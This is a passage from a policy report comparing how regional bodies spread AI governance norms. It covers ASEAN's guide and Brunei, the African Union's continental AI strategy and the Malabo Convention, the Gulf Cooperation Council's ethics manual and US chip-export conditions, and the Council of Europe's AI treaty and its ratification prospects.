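Much national policy could not have originated with the guide. The six members with AI strategies had them before it appeared, and Thailand was already working from the EU's text. Vietnam's lawmakers could have used either, but their law's structure suggests they used the EU's.

Brunei is the clearest case of ASEAN's influence. It had no AI strategy before 2024. In 2025 it published a national guide on AI governance and ethics, and named ASEAN's guide as a key source. Both the timing and the named source support the view that norms spread to Brunei through the region, although much of what it received originally came from Singapore, the OECD and UNESCO.

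Comparing members with non-members is harder because few similar countries nearby are outside ASEAN. Kazakhstan, which shares no bloc with Vietnam or the EU, is a useful comparison for Vietnam. Its law also grades AI in three levels and took effect two months before Vietnam's, so Vietnam could evidently have passed its law without ASEAN.

ASEAN membership alone does not produce policy either. Cambodia, Laos and Myanmar have had the same guide as Brunei since 2024, but all three were still working on their first national AI strategies in February 2026. In Cambodia, an assessment using UNESCO's method, not ASEAN's, set out what was missing.

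## The African Union's continental AI strategy

The African Union (AU) has 55 member states, five times as many as ASEAN, and its main text on AI is also voluntary. The AU's Executive Council adopted the Continental AI Strategy in July 2024. Six members already had national strategies, and UNESCO staff had helped write the continental one, so the AU cannot have been the original source of much African AI policy. It may still have passed ideas on to governments that started later.

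### What the strategy asks for

AU ministers asked for a working group on AI in 2019 and approved an outline of a strategy in November 2023. The AU Commission, the organisation's secretariat, held online consultations in April 2024. Communications ministers endorsed the strategy that June, according to the African Union's *African Ministers Adopt Landmark Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy, African Digital Compact* (2024). The Executive Council adopted it in Accra five weeks later.

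The African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) calls on each member state to write a national AI strategy and set up a system for governing AI. It also asks governments to train specialists and keep them in Africa, support start-ups, raise funding domestically and develop safety rules for advanced systems. Governments face no penalty for not following these recommendations.

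The Commission's own list is longer and includes an implementation plan, model laws that states can adapt, a regional fund and a yearly conference on AI safety. Its most ambitious item is an independent ethics board that would review applications from research groups wanting to build large new AI systems that could significantly affect African societies. This is closer to licensing than anything in ASEAN's guide, but the AU cannot make a developer in California apply.

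The strategy's first phase, in 2025 and 2026, covers governance frameworks, national strategies, training and fundraising. After a review in 2027, the main projects run from 2028 to 2030. The strategy has no budget. The AU commits to raising money with its members and partners but gives no total. The AU wants African AI to depend mainly on African public and private investment, but it describes African private investment as insignificant so far.

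### Data, languages and skills

Data sovereignty here means that African countries decide how others use data about their people. The AU observes that a handful of companies hold most of this data. It wants governments to open up public datasets and pool them across borders while protecting privacy. The Bennett School of Public Policy found that the AU and ASEAN both put data sovereignty first to build their own AI capacity, whereas APEC and the G20 promote cross-border data flows. The AU's concept of "data justice" concerns whom data represents, leaves out or discriminates against, according to the Global Center on AI Governance's *Toward AI Governance Alignment in Africa, Middle East, and Türkiye (AMET) Region* (2026).

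In April 2026 the AU's Peace and Security Council, which normally deals with conflicts, went further and called for policies that support keeping data inside the country, technology transfer and disclosure of source code. Keeping data inside each country can conflict with the plan to pool it. If Kenya and Tanzania each required health records to stay in the country, for example, researchers would struggle to combine them into one Swahili medical dataset. Local storage also needs data centres. Africa has about 15% of the world's population but, according to the strategy, 1.8% of its large data centres.

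The AU is concerned that generative AI works mainly in English and reflects the outlook of rich countries. It recommends digitising African languages and investing in software that can process them. This is partly a safety measure, because if a farming assistant misunderstands Hausa, better training data will help its users more than a notice that they are talking to a machine.

Under the strategy, governments should first fully apply their existing laws, such as those on privacy, consumer protection and competition, and then look for gaps, such as the approval of AI as a medical device. Akana and King'ori, in *The African Union's Continental AI Strategy*, an analysis for the Future of Privacy Forum, expect data protection laws to play a key role. The AU also recommends risk-based regulation, but it sorts risks by type into environmental risks, system-level risks, structural risks and risks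 to African values. Okolo and Raji point out that this differs from the EU's classification. A regulator could not use the AU's groups to decide which systems need the strictest checks.

Putting capacity first makes sense where nobody could enforce a new law, which is the doubt about Peru's law. But capacity may take decades to build, and foreign systems are arriving now. In May 2025 Selma Malika Haddadi, the AU Commission's deputy chair, said Africa had just 1% of the world's AI computing capacity, according to the African Union's *Africa Declares AI a Strategic Priority* (2025).

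### What the AU has delivered

Haddadi was speaking at a conference in Addis Ababa that drew participants from more than 40 African countries. The conference declared AI a strategic priority for the continent. In February 2026 the AU's heads of state named Ethiopia's prime minister, Abiy Ahmed, as its champion for AI and digital health. The AU's development agency has a separate plan for the same years, AUDA-NEPAD's *AI Roadmap for Africa*. The items that need money or legal drafting have produced fewer results. Most of the evidence comes from the African Union Peace and Security Council's *Communiqué* (2026).

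| Item in the strategy | Position |
|---|---|
| Five-year implementation plan | In use by April 2025 |
| Expert group on AI, peace and security | Set up as an advisory group; working on a policy brief in April 2026 |
| Common African positions for global talks | A position on AI, peace, security, democracy and development was unfinished in April 2026 |
| Regional AI fund | Not yet established in April 2026 |
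| Centre of excellence on AI safety and security | In April 2026 the Council told the Commission to "explore" a centre of excellence on AI |
| Model laws | In April 2026 the Council was still calling for the "progressive development" of regulatory frameworks |
| Review of the whole strategy | Due in 2027 |

The first entry is based on an AU statement carried by Future Media News (2025), which describes the plan as a way to help members build AI into their national development plans. The first phase ends this month, so the fund and the model laws are either late or about to be.

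The unfinished common position matters because coordination may be the AU's best chance of influence. *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?* (Spiniello, 2026) presents the strategy as an example of how African states can agree on shared priorities before international negotiations reach their final stages. Three months before the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI in July 2026, the Council was still asking the Commission to speed up work on the common position.

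Njaaga's *Who gets a say as Africa races to write AI rules?* reports that a new Africa Public Interest AI Council will advise governments on technology rules, local languages and data ownership. The council does not appear to be an AU organ.

### Which national strategies came first

An annex to the continental strategy lists the stand-alone national strategies in place in July 2024. Okolo and Raji list the countries that had a strategy or a draft a year later. Comparing the two lists shows roughly the order in which the national strategies appeared.

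| Country | National strategy | Relation to the continental strategy |
|---|---|---|
| Mauritius | 2018 | Six years earlier |
| Algeria, Egypt | 2021 | Three years earlier |
| Benin, Rwanda, Senegal | 2023 | The year before |
| Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Nigeria, Tunisia | Strategy or draft by July 2025 | The AU had already noted their work on AI policy |
| Lesotho, Zambia | Strategy or draft by July 2025 | In neither of the AU's lists |
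| Gabon | Unfinished in November 2026 | Two years later |

The first six could not have copied or cited the AU strategy because it did not yet exist. Mauritius also preceded the OECD's principles. Five of the next seven had started work before the AU adopted its strategy, though they may have changed their drafts afterwards. Lesotho, Zambia and Gabon are therefore the most likely cases of AU influence, but they may also have begun earlier than these lists indicate.

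The number of African countries with an AI strategy or draft seems to have risen from six to 13 in the year after July 2024, but much of the rise comes from counting drafts. African governments had also been slow to start. The AU counts 67 countries worldwide that developed AI strategies between 2017 and 2023, and the six in its annex would be about 9% of them. Some catching up was therefore likely even without a continental strategy.

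Every African state belongs to the AU, so its members cannot be compared with non-members in the region. Researchers comparing policy texts have found that AU members' policies match their regional strategy more closely than the policies of other blocs' members match theirs. But several AU members wrote their strategies before the AU wrote its own, and the AU described those strategies in its annex. Some of the resemblance may therefore have come from the AU following its members.

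### Rwanda and Nigeria

Rwanda's 2023 policy aims to make the country Africa's "AI lab". It covers skills, an open and secure data system, AI in public services and responsible adoption by business, all of which also appear in the continental strategy published the following year. Germany's development agency, GIZ, and The Future Society, an international think tank, helped Rwanda's government prepare the policy. Rwanda also has a Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, part of a World Economic Forum network, to support the use of AI in government. Rwanda therefore took up these themes without the AU's strategy, through its government's own ambitions and the help of GIZ and The Future Society.

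Nigeria published a draft strategy in August 2024, a month after the AU's, which was too soon for the continental text to have shaped much of it. The AU had already named Nigeria as a country taking significant steps. In December 2024 Nigeria's House of Representatives passed four merged AI bills at second reading, including one from 2023 that predates the AU's strategy. The 2023 bill provides for risk assessment and penalties but does not sort systems into risk levels, so it follows neither the EU's model nor the AU's advice to apply existing laws first.

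Nigeria shares the AU's interest in sovereignty. Its guidelines encourage public bodies to buy technology with a minimum share of local content, although the Global Center on AI Governance reports uneven enforcement. Nigeria's large technology sector also gives it reasons for such a policy that are independent of the AU.

Kenya launched its national AI strategy in March 2025, but the Robotics Society of Kenya had already proposed a bill to license robotics and AI in 2023. According to Okolo and Raji, critics found the bill's approach narrow and its enforcement weak.

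### The outside helpers

The African Union's *Draft Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (May 2024) credits UNESCO with technical and financial support. The final version mentions only technical support, but lists five UNESCO staff among the contributors and recommends UNESCO's tools for assessing a country's readiness for AI and a system's ethical impact.

The wording also suggests more influence from UNESCO than from the OECD. The AU defines AI as simulating "the processes of natural intelligence" and warns that no universal definition exists. UNESCO's text is similar on both points. The AU does not use the OECD's more precise definition. It does mention the EU's AI Act, along with Canadian and British proposals, as practice to take into account, and Okolo and Raji cite research that found some shared language with the Act.

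Both the AU and its members receive other outside support. Canadian and Swedish development agencies fund the African Observatory on Responsible AI, which the AU wants to use in carrying out its strategy. GIZ provides AI training and policy advice in several countries. Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments and companies, published its own AI blueprint before the AU's strategy, and one of its staff contributed to the strategy. *Gabon Moves to Finalise National AI Strategy for 2026–2030* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that development partners reviewed Gabon's draft strategy alongside officials.

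These shared advisers are probably the main reason African strategies look alike. An adviser who has worked on one country's strategy will take the same headings and reading list to the next. The AU has mostly collected these ideas and put an African name on them, which may make it easier for a government to accept advice that a foreign donor paid for. It has added more of its own ideas on data, languages and African values.

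The East African Community, a smaller bloc that includes Kenya, Rwanda and Uganda, may now be doing something similar. It was finalising an AI strategy for 2026–2031 in May, according to *EAC in the Global AI Discourse* (EAC Germany, 2026), published on the site of the bloc's partnership with Germany. The draft was before ministers in November (Whitehead, 2026, *East African Community Moves Towards Regional AI Strategy*).

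### The Malabo Convention as a precedent

The AU has tried to write binding digital rules before. Officials drafted its Convention on Cyber Security and Personal Data Protection in 2011, and heads of state adopted it in Malabo, Equatorial Guinea, in 2014, according to Chatham House's *The AU took important action on cybersecurity at its 2024 summit* (2024). A state that ratifies the convention commits to bringing its laws into line with it. The convention needed 15 ratifications to take effect. Senegal ratified it in August 2016 and Mauritania, the fifteenth state, in May 2023, according to Power Law Africa's *African Union* (2023). It entered into force on 8 June 2023, about nine years after its adoption.

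Ratifications have grown slowly since. Chatham House's *The AU can help African countries adopt the UN cybercrime convention* (2025) counted 16 in October 2025. The Youth Democracy Cohort, which argues for ratification, counted 20 as of 2026. Even the higher figure covers little more than a third of the members.

Which countries have ratified the Malabo Convention matters more than how many have. Algeria, Egypt, Ethiopia, Kenya, Morocco, Nigeria and South Africa had not ratified it when it took effect, according to EU Cyber Direct's *Africa's Cybersecurity Treaty Enters into Force*. Egypt, Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa received over 83% of Africa's funding for AI start-ups in the first quarter of 2025, according to AU figures. A binding AI treaty with the same gaps would not cover most of the companies it was meant to govern. Campaigners in Kenya were still urging ratification in September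 2026 (Naliaka, 2026, *Stakeholders urge ratification of Malabo Convention for effective digital governance in Kenya*).

Having an AI strategy does not seem to make a government more willing to join the treaty. Of the six countries with early strategies, Mauritius, Rwanda and Senegal had ratified it before it took effect, but Egypt had not. According to a list dated July 2024, Benin had signed but not ratified it, and Algeria had done neither (African Union, 2024).

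Chatham House blames the convention's design for the delay in ratification. The convention combines electronic transactions, data protection and cybersecurity in a single text, whereas African countries have generally passed separate laws on the latter two, with different definitions and rules of evidence. A government that objects to one part has to reject the whole. While the convention was waiting for ratifications, the number of African countries with a data protection law more than doubled in a decade, according to the continental strategy. Some of these laws, such as Kenya's, drew on the EU's.

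Okolo and Raji see the continental AI strategy as a foundation for a binding instrument, and in April 2026 the Peace and Security Council raised the possibility of a charter. If the AU adopted an AI treaty in 2027, when the strategy is due for review, and ratification took as long as it did for the Malabo Convention, the treaty would take effect in 2036, six years after the strategy's period ends. A treaty as broad as the strategy, which covers topics from copyright to military AI, would give governments even more reasons to hold back from ratifying. Several short treaties might do better, since a state could ratify the ones it accepts. Model laws would not need ratification, because each parliament could pass its own version, but nothing would stop those versions from diverging.

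## The Gulf states' common manual on AI ethics

The Gulf Cooperation Council (GCC) should find it easier than the African Union to agree on a common AI rule. It has only six members: Bahrain, Kuwait, Oman, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). All six are Arab monarchies with income from oil or gas, and since founding the GCC in 1981 they have adopted some binding common laws, including one on customs. For AI they chose guidance instead of a binding law, and in November 2023 their ministers approved a Guiding Manual on the Ethics of AI Use, which Bahrain had proposed. Bahrain is also the only government that has clearly adopted it.

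### How the manual came about

The manual came from the committee of ministers responsible for digital government. The committee approved the creation of a team on AI and emerging technologies in June 2021, according to the GCC General Secretariat (2025), the organisation's permanent staff. Bahrain's Information & eGovernment Authority (iGA, 2023) reported that the ministers approved the manual in Muscat on 9 November 2023, at their first meeting since July 2020.

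Little followed at first. Bahrain promoted the guideline at a 2024 AI summit in Riyadh, according to Al-Khalifa's *FALQs*, a survey of Gulf AI rules for the US Law Library of Congress. In May 2025 senior officials endorsed the guideline again and asked Bahrain to organise workshops, according to The Daily Tribune's *Bahrain to Lead Unified GCC AI Strategy Following Key eGovernment Summit*.

iGA's *Bahrain Launches National AI Policy and Adopts GCC Ethics Manual* (2025) summarises the manual's core principles as human autonomy, safe and reliable systems, justice and non-discrimination, and privacy and data security. These would fit almost any list of AI principles. The manual's call for AI to respect Islamic principles and the GCC's national identity is more distinctive. *AI Governance in the GCC States* (Albous, Al-Jayyousi and Stephens, 2025) suggests what Islamic ethics could add in general.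 For example, the duty to protect people's modesty could guide rules on personal data and might conflict with facial recognition.

The ministers who approved the manual run public services, so its natural audience is officials. The manual complements Bahrain's own policy, which is mainly for decision-makers, legislators and government staff who build digital services. iGA announced no penalties with either text.

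### Guidance for prosecutors

The GCC's attorneys general and public prosecutors had adopted a more specific text about three weeks earlier, on 16 October 2023. The GCC General Secretariat's *وثيقة أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي في أعمال النيابة العامة والادعاء العام* (2023) offers member states non-binding guidance on using AI in prosecutions. It has eight principles: fairness, oversight, transparency, explainability, safety, human values, sustainability and privacy.

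A prosecutor's office that followed the guidance would tell the parties to a case when AI had helped produce a decision about them, such as a penalty issued without a full trial, and they could ask for an explanation. Parties would keep the right to a decision by a human prosecutor and could challenge automated decisions. The office could not blame the software for a mistake and would have to identify who was responsible at each stage.

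The prosecutors may have taken their list from the UAE. Its first five principles match the first five in the UAE government's *AI Ethics Principles & Guidelines* (2022), in the same order, though the UAE document calls the second one accountability. Both lists also separate transparency and explainability, which the OECD combines. This suggests borrowing but doesn't prove it, because all of these headings are common.

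### What each member did

| | Own text on AI ethics | Data protection law | Part in the GCC's digital work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bahrain | National policy, July 2025 | 2019 | Proposed the manual; leads work on a common AI strategy |
| Kuwait | Principles in its national strategy | 2024, for telecoms and IT providers only | Hosted the May 2025 meeting |
| Oman | Principles in its national strategy | 2022 | Proposed frameworks for AI in public services and in climate forecasting |
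| Qatar | Ministry principles and guidelines | 2016 | Prepared a common framework for digital access |
| Saudi Arabia | Principles, September 2023; guide, April 2024 | 2023 | Its AI ethics centre works with the General Secretariat |
| UAE | Principles, December 2022; charter, June 2024 | 2021 | Improving the GCC's shared web portal |

Saudi Arabia and the UAE had published ethics principles before ministers approved the manual, and their later texts also seem to draw little on it. In April 2024 the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA) issued a guide for executives, *أخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2024). It uses the OECD's five headings, including the short title "human values and fairness", which the OECD replaced a month later. The guide has sections on SDAIA's work at the global and national levels, but none on the Gulf. The UAE's 2024 charter has 12 principles. Al-Khalifa's survey links the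 charter to the country's national AI strategy and mentions the common Gulf guideline only under Bahrain.

Qatar's communications ministry (MCIT) lists its own ethics principles in its *Guidelines*. Four years before the manual, Qatar's 2019 national strategy already required any framework to be consistent with the country's social, cultural and religious norms, which is close to the manual's most distinctive idea. Oman chaired the meeting that approved the manual, but its later proposals were for practical uses of AI. Kuwait's telecoms regulator set out a vision for ethical AI in government in October 2025, according to Arab Times' *Kuwait implements new strategies to drive innovation and digital transformation* (2025). There is no good evidence that any of these three countries drew on the manual.

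Bahrain's July 2025 policy lists the manual alongside the data protection law and other national rules that public bodies should comply with. But Bahrain had proposed the manual itself, so it was adopting a regional version of its own idea. The GCC's approval may have made the policy easier to promote at home, but it did not bring Bahrain a norm from elsewhere, whereas ASEAN's guide did so for Brunei.

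The rest of the GCC's AI work follows the same pattern, in which one member proposes a project, the committee approves it, and it becomes a GCC text. By October 2025, the General Secretariat had included Oman's two frameworks in its list of achievements. The common strategy was still in preparation then, and Jasem Albudaiwi, the GCC's secretary-general, said the lack of unified legislative standards remained a challenge. iGA's *Kingdom of Bahrain Chairs the 28th Meeting of the GCC Digital Government* (2026) reports that senior officials, meeting in May 2026 with Bahrain as chair, reviewed a workshop on carrying out UNESCO's Recommendation. It mentions neither the manual nor the strategy.

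### Six strategies compared

Albous and colleagues provide the most systematic comparison of the six states. They analysed one national AI strategy from each, published between 2018 and 2024, and used laws, official statements and press reports as background. Two of them coded the texts separately and agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.78 (a measure of agreement that corrects for chance, where 1 is perfect). They had Arabic texts translated into English and then back into Arabic as a check.

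The study found that governments relied on soft law, an approach it calls "soft regulation". Four new governance documents appeared in 2024, but only one new legal provision. All six strategies mention privacy and five mention accountability. Only three mention human oversight, and three mention robustness and safety.

The study also scores each principle by taking the natural logarithm of six divided by the number of strategies that mention it. Privacy, which all six mention, scores ln(6/6) = 0, while "benefit to humanity", which only Qatar mentions, scores ln(6/1) ≈ 1.79. A high score means that a principle is rare, not that it is important. With only six documents, the scores add little to a simple count of the strategies that mention each principle.

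Albous and colleagues' comparison with the EU is less convincing. They find that the Gulf strategies share the AI Act's ethical principles and take this as a sign that global standards are gaining influence. But principles such as fairness and transparency are so common that the overlap doesn't show where Gulf officials found them. The differences are more informative. The strategies recommend human oversight for all AI, whereas the Act requires it for high-risk systems.

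The study measures what governments wrote, which it acknowledges may differ from practice. It is also inconsistent about Bahrain, crediting all six states with comprehensive strategies but saying elsewhere that Bahrain has none. Its coverage stops in January 2025, five months before Saudi Arabia adhered to the OECD's principles.

### Laws and institutions since 2025

Little since then contradicts the finding that Gulf regulation is soft. None of the five non-EU countries identified earlier as having a general AI law is in the Gulf. Bahrain came closest in April 2024, when the upper house of its parliament unanimously approved a bill of 38 articles. The bill would require a licence to develop or sell AI, bar AI alone from making decisions about a person's life or liberty, and punish offenders with up to three years in prison. Its licensing rule for developers is stricter than anything in the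 EU's Act.

Al-Khalifa describes the Bahraini bill as enacted, but also reports that it went to the government for formal drafting before returning to parliament, so it was still a proposal. iGA's July 2025 list of the laws behind the national policy did not include an AI law.

In April 2025 Saudi Arabia's communications regulator, CST, consulted on a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would let foreign governments and companies run data centres in the kingdom under another country's law. The law would attract foreign customers by leaving many of the rules to their home governments. In July 2026 CST published *الدليل التوعوي لتبني الذكاء الاصطناعي لدى الشركات التقنية* (2026), an explicitly non-binding guide for technology companies. In June 2026 the UAE announced an AI and data authority that will take over the work of three government bodies, according to Global Government Forum's *UAE creates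 dedicated artificial intelligence and data authority* (2026).

### Chips, suppliers and data

The UAE and Saudi Arabia want to host some of the world's largest AI data centres, which need advanced chips. These chips are mostly American designs and need a US export licence, which gives Washington a kind of leverage that the GCC's committee lacks.

The first major test was G42, an AI holding company in Abu Dhabi that had used Chinese equipment. In late 2023 its chief executive said it would phase out Chinese hardware to keep its American partners. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024, with an assurance agreement, developed with the American and Emirati governments, that committed both companies to standards on security and responsible AI. *Gulf governments take ‘business friendly’ approach to AI regulation*, an analysis by the law firm Pinsent Masons, treats the investment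 as a sign of how quickly AI is developing in the region.

Later deals made the conditions more explicit. When the US and UAE announced a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi in May 2025, the UAE committed to further aligning its national security regulations with America's, including protections against the diversion of US technology. In November 2025 the US Commerce Department authorised G42 and Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's advanced GB300 chips, provided they met security and reporting requirements.

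These conditions probably do more than the manual to change what companies do, since a company that breaks them could lose its next shipment of chips. G42 changed its suppliers, and no one has traced a comparable change to the manual. But the conditions mainly concern who can get at the chips, because their purpose is to keep American technology away from China. They do not cover whether a doctor in an Abu Dhabi hospital has to check an AI diagnosis, which is the kind of question an ethics manual is for. Microsoft's agreement with G42 is a partial exception because it covers responsible AI as well as security. The conditions also apply to only a few companies in two of the six states.

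The chip conditions have also allowed the use of Chinese software. In early 2025 Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, was running DeepSeek's models in its own data centre. That September, G42 and Abu Dhabi's AI university released K2 Think, a reasoning model they had built on one from China's Alibaba. As in Southeast Asia, Chinese suppliers may have more influence on the technology than on the rules.

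European data law has had a more direct effect on Gulf rules, but through individual states. The rules closest to the EU's GDPR are those of the Dubai International Financial Centre, a business zone with its own commercial laws, according to Albous and colleagues. In September 2023, two months before ministers approved the manual, the centre introduced the region's first binding rules on personal data processed by AI and other autonomous systems. It probably did so to reassure foreign banks, since no Gulf state had an EU adequacy decision. The EU has AI partnership tracks elsewhere but none with Arab states, according to a College of Europe policy brief.

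### Neighbours and rival charters

Evidence from Arab states outside the GCC gives little reason to credit the bloc with the spread of AI ethics principles. Jordan adopted a national AI ethics charter in 2022 and Egypt in 2023, both before the GCC manual existed. The comparison is imperfect because both countries are poorer than most Gulf states, but if anything, having fewer resources should have made adopting a charter harder.

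The manual now competes with other regional texts. The Arab League's educational and cultural organisation published a charter on AI ethics in June 2025 (ALECSO, 2025). AICTO, another Arab body, produced *الميثاق العربي لأخلاقيات الذكاء الاصطناعي* (2025), a guidance document meant as a common Arab reference. All six GCC states belong to the Arab League, so a Kuwaiti official looking for regional principles can choose from at least three sets, as well as UNESCO's.

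Saudi Arabia and Qatar have put their recent diplomatic effort into groups wider than the GCC. In July 2026 the Digital Cooperation Organisation (DCO), a Riyadh-based group whose members include Cyprus, launched a guidebook on ethical AI for policymakers with SDAIA, Saudi Arabia's data and AI authority (Cyprus Mail, *DCO launches AI guidebook to help governments develop regulation*, 2026). The guidebook builds on an earlier declaration made in Riyadh and on the DCO's own principles (DCO, 2026). The same week, Qatar announced a Global Alliance for AI Ethics at the UN's talks in Geneva (Gulf Times, *Qatar announces launch of the Global Alliance for AI Ethics*, 2026). A government that sponsors a text in one of these groups can hope to reach far more countries than the five other GCC members.

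## The Council of Europe's AI treaty

The Council of Europe, a regional organisation, drafted a binding treaty on AI with help from governments on four other continents, whereas the Gulf states wrote a voluntary manual for themselves. By December 2026, 20 states and the EU had signed the treaty, but only the EU had ratified it, so it was not yet in force.

The Council of Europe is separate from the EU. Western European governments founded it in 1949 to protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and the European Court of Human Rights is part of it. Its 46 members include all 27 EU countries as well as Britain, Switzerland, Türkiye and Ukraine. Its committees draft treaties, which bind only the governments that ratify them. It cannot pass laws for its members, as the EU can.

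### Who negotiated it

The Council of Europe began studying a possible AI treaty in 2019, and a new committee started drafting in 2022. According to the Council, 11 non-member states took part: Argentina, Australia, Canada, Costa Rica, the Holy See, Israel, Japan, Mexico, Peru, the United States and Uruguay. All but the Holy See are outside Europe. No African government took part, nor did China, India or Russia.

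The fullest account of the talks is Hoxtell's *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (2025), written for a research project on the EU's role in global governance. It draws on seven interviews, mostly with people who took part in the talks, some of whom have an interest in defending the result. Only Council of Europe members could vote, yet Hoxtell finds that the United States and the European Commission dominated the negotiations. The Commission did not want the treaty to conflict with the AI Act, so it slowed them until EU governments gave it a mandate in November 2022. Negotiations began in earnest the following spring, and the treaty opened for signature in Vilnius on 5 September 2024.

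### What the non-Europeans changed

The main dispute was over whether the treaty should cover private companies. American negotiators said from the start that they could accept binding rules only for public bodies and contractors working for them. Congress had not regulated private AI, and President Biden's 2023 order on AI applied mostly to federal agencies. Britain, Canada, Japan and Israel supported the American position, according to Euractiv's *EU’s AI ambitions at risk* (2023). The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a government opted out.

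The December draft of the treaty (Council of Europe, 2023) still contained three rival versions of its scope. Two covered all AI activities that could interfere with human rights, whoever carried them out, though one of these let governments deal with companies "progressively". The third covered public authorities and those acting for them, and asked governments only to take "appropriate steps" on companies. The final text is closest to the third.

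The United States wanted a stricter rule on national security than EU governments did. It expected the treaty to be open to any government, and hoped that duties on security agencies would keep out states that abuse human rights, such as China. EU governments insisted that security was a matter for each state. They had just won the same exemption in the AI Act, and they gave the Commission no mandate to negotiate on it. The United States gave way, so the treaty's exemption for national security came mainly from Europe.

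Negotiators also weakened other parts of the December draft. Most versions of the security exemption covered only "essential" interests, but the final text drops that word. Negotiators reduced an article on preserving health, and possibly the environment, to a line in the preamble and removed a proposed article on protecting whistleblowers. The draft would have required governments to set up mechanisms for banning uses of AI that are incompatible with human rights, but the final text requires them to "assess the need" for a ban. The drafts do not show which governments asked for these changes.

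### What the treaty requires

The Council of Europe's AI treaty, the Framework Convention (2024), requires governments to protect dignity, equality and privacy, make AI transparent and reliable, and ensure that someone is accountable for harm. They also need rules for finding and reducing risks, and those rules should be stricter where harm is more likely or more severe.

Suppose a city council uses software to decide who receives housing benefit. If the software could significantly affect people's rights, the treaty requires the government to ensure that the council documents the software, and that a rejected applicant can get enough information to contest the decision and complain to an authority. If the applicant asks a chatbot for help, the government must "seek to ensure" that the chatbot is identified as a machine. An independent body with sufficient powers and staff must oversee compliance.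 Each government reports to a conference of the treaty's members within two years of joining. The treaty sets no fines, and members settle disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

If a private bank uses similar software to refuse loans, the government still has to address the risks, but it can choose how. According to the European Commission's (2025) ratification proposal, it can apply the treaty's own duties to companies or take "other appropriate measures". It has to declare its choice when it signs or ratifies. Norway chose to apply the duties and Ukraine chose other measures, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*. The EU declared that it would apply the duties through the AI Act. Two months later, EU lawmakers postponed the Act's high-risk duties, including those for credit decisions.

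A government that does nothing about private AI would break the treaty, so Hoxtell goes a little too far in calling this arrangement an opt-in and at times writing as if the treaty left companies out. But the treaty does not define "appropriate", so a government could argue that a voluntary code is enough.

The treaty has three exemptions:

- **National security.** Governments do not have to apply the treaty to AI that protects their national security interests, such as an intelligence agency's facial recognition system. The text adds an "understanding" that they will respect international law and democratic institutions.
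- **National defence.** The treaty does not cover defence at all, so an army's targeting software is outside it.
- **Research and development.** Systems that are not yet available for use are exempt unless testing could interfere with people's rights. A trial on real benefit claimants would probably be covered.

### Signatures and ratifications

Golpayegani and colleagues counted 18 countries and the EU as signatories in March 2026, with no ratifications. North Macedonia signed in May and Albania in June, and the EU ratified on 15 May, as the Council of Europe (2026) announced. Fifteen of the 20 signatory states are Council members, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

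The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them by Council of Europe member states. The EU counts towards the five but is not a member state, so at least four more signatories have to ratify, including three Council members. Those three will probably come from the 15 European states outside the EU that have signed, because the EU signed on behalf of its 27 countries and none of them has signed separately. Even if four signatories ratified this month, a three-month waiting period means the treaty would not take effect until 1 April 2027.

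Ten of those 15 states are candidates to join the EU or, like Norway, in the European Economic Area, so they would have to adopt much of the AI Act anyway. The treaty could therefore enter into force and change little about how companies in those countries use AI.

The United States signed the treaty under President Biden but has not ratified it. Hoxtell considers ratification "highly unlikely" under President Trump, who rescinded Biden's order on AI. The US government also opposes global AI standards, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). Jacob Helberg, a State Department official, said the government saw possible benefits in working with other countries on cybersecurity, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, but had not decided how to proceed. It could cooperate on all of these without joining a human rights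 treaty.

A country that did not help negotiate the treaty, such as Brazil or Kenya, can join only after the treaty is in force and every existing party has agreed to invite it. Hoxtell's description of the treaty as open to any state is therefore only partly true. Brazil, Cameroon, Chile, Ecuador, Ghana and South Korea have shown interest in becoming observers in the Council's work on AI.

### Two earlier treaties that spread

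The Council of Europe has a good record of exporting treaties, though a slow one. Its Convention on Cybercrime, usually called the Budapest Convention, opened for signature in November 2001. It makes states criminalise offences such as hacking and helps their police to obtain electronic evidence from one another. By July 2026 it had 82 parties, 37 of them outside Europe, according to the Council of Europe's *Joining the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Combining that list with the Council of Europe's *Milestones* gives the approximate pace:

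| By the end of | Non-European parties to the Budapest Convention |
|---|---|
| 2005 | 0 |
| 2010 | 1 (the United States, in 2006) |
| 2015 | 8 |
| 2021 | 21 |
| July 2026 | 37 |

Four non-European states helped negotiate the Budapest Convention. The United States took five years to ratify it, Japan and Canada took at least ten, and South Africa still has not. Five non-European countries signed the AI treaty within a year of its opening, but given this record, their signatures are weak evidence of how many will ratify it, or when.

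Convention 108, the Council's data protection treaty, spread even more slowly. It opened for signature in 1981, and its first non-European party, Uruguay, joined in 2013. At least eight countries outside Europe now belong to it, including Argentina, Mexico, Morocco and Senegal.

The Budapest Convention has also influenced states that have not joined it. By December 2025, 164 states, twice the number that are party to it, had used it as a guide or source for their own laws, according to the Council of Europe's *Benefits of acceding*. The Council promotes the treaty, however, and its count may include states that borrowed from it only loosely.

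Governments have less reason to join the AI treaty than the Budapest Convention. Countries in the Budapest Convention get faster help from foreign police, which they need when a suspect's emails are stored abroad, while members of the AI treaty will get a seat at a conference and a commitment to share information. The Council also offers HUDERIA, its method for assessing the risks of AI, to governments that have not signed the treaty. This helps the norms spread but removes another reason to join. About 30 countries took part in a HUDERIA training course in June 2025.

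### Whether the weaker duties were worth it

Campaign groups criticised the treaty for being vague about companies, arguing that most of the danger to human rights comes from AI that companies design and use. Opinio Juris' *Understanding the Scope of the Council of Europe Framework Convention on AI* (2024) adds that this vagueness makes the law less predictable, and criticises the "blanket exemption" for national security. Governments also kept campaigners out of the drafting group. Campaigners could comment in the wider meetings, but had little time to study each draft.

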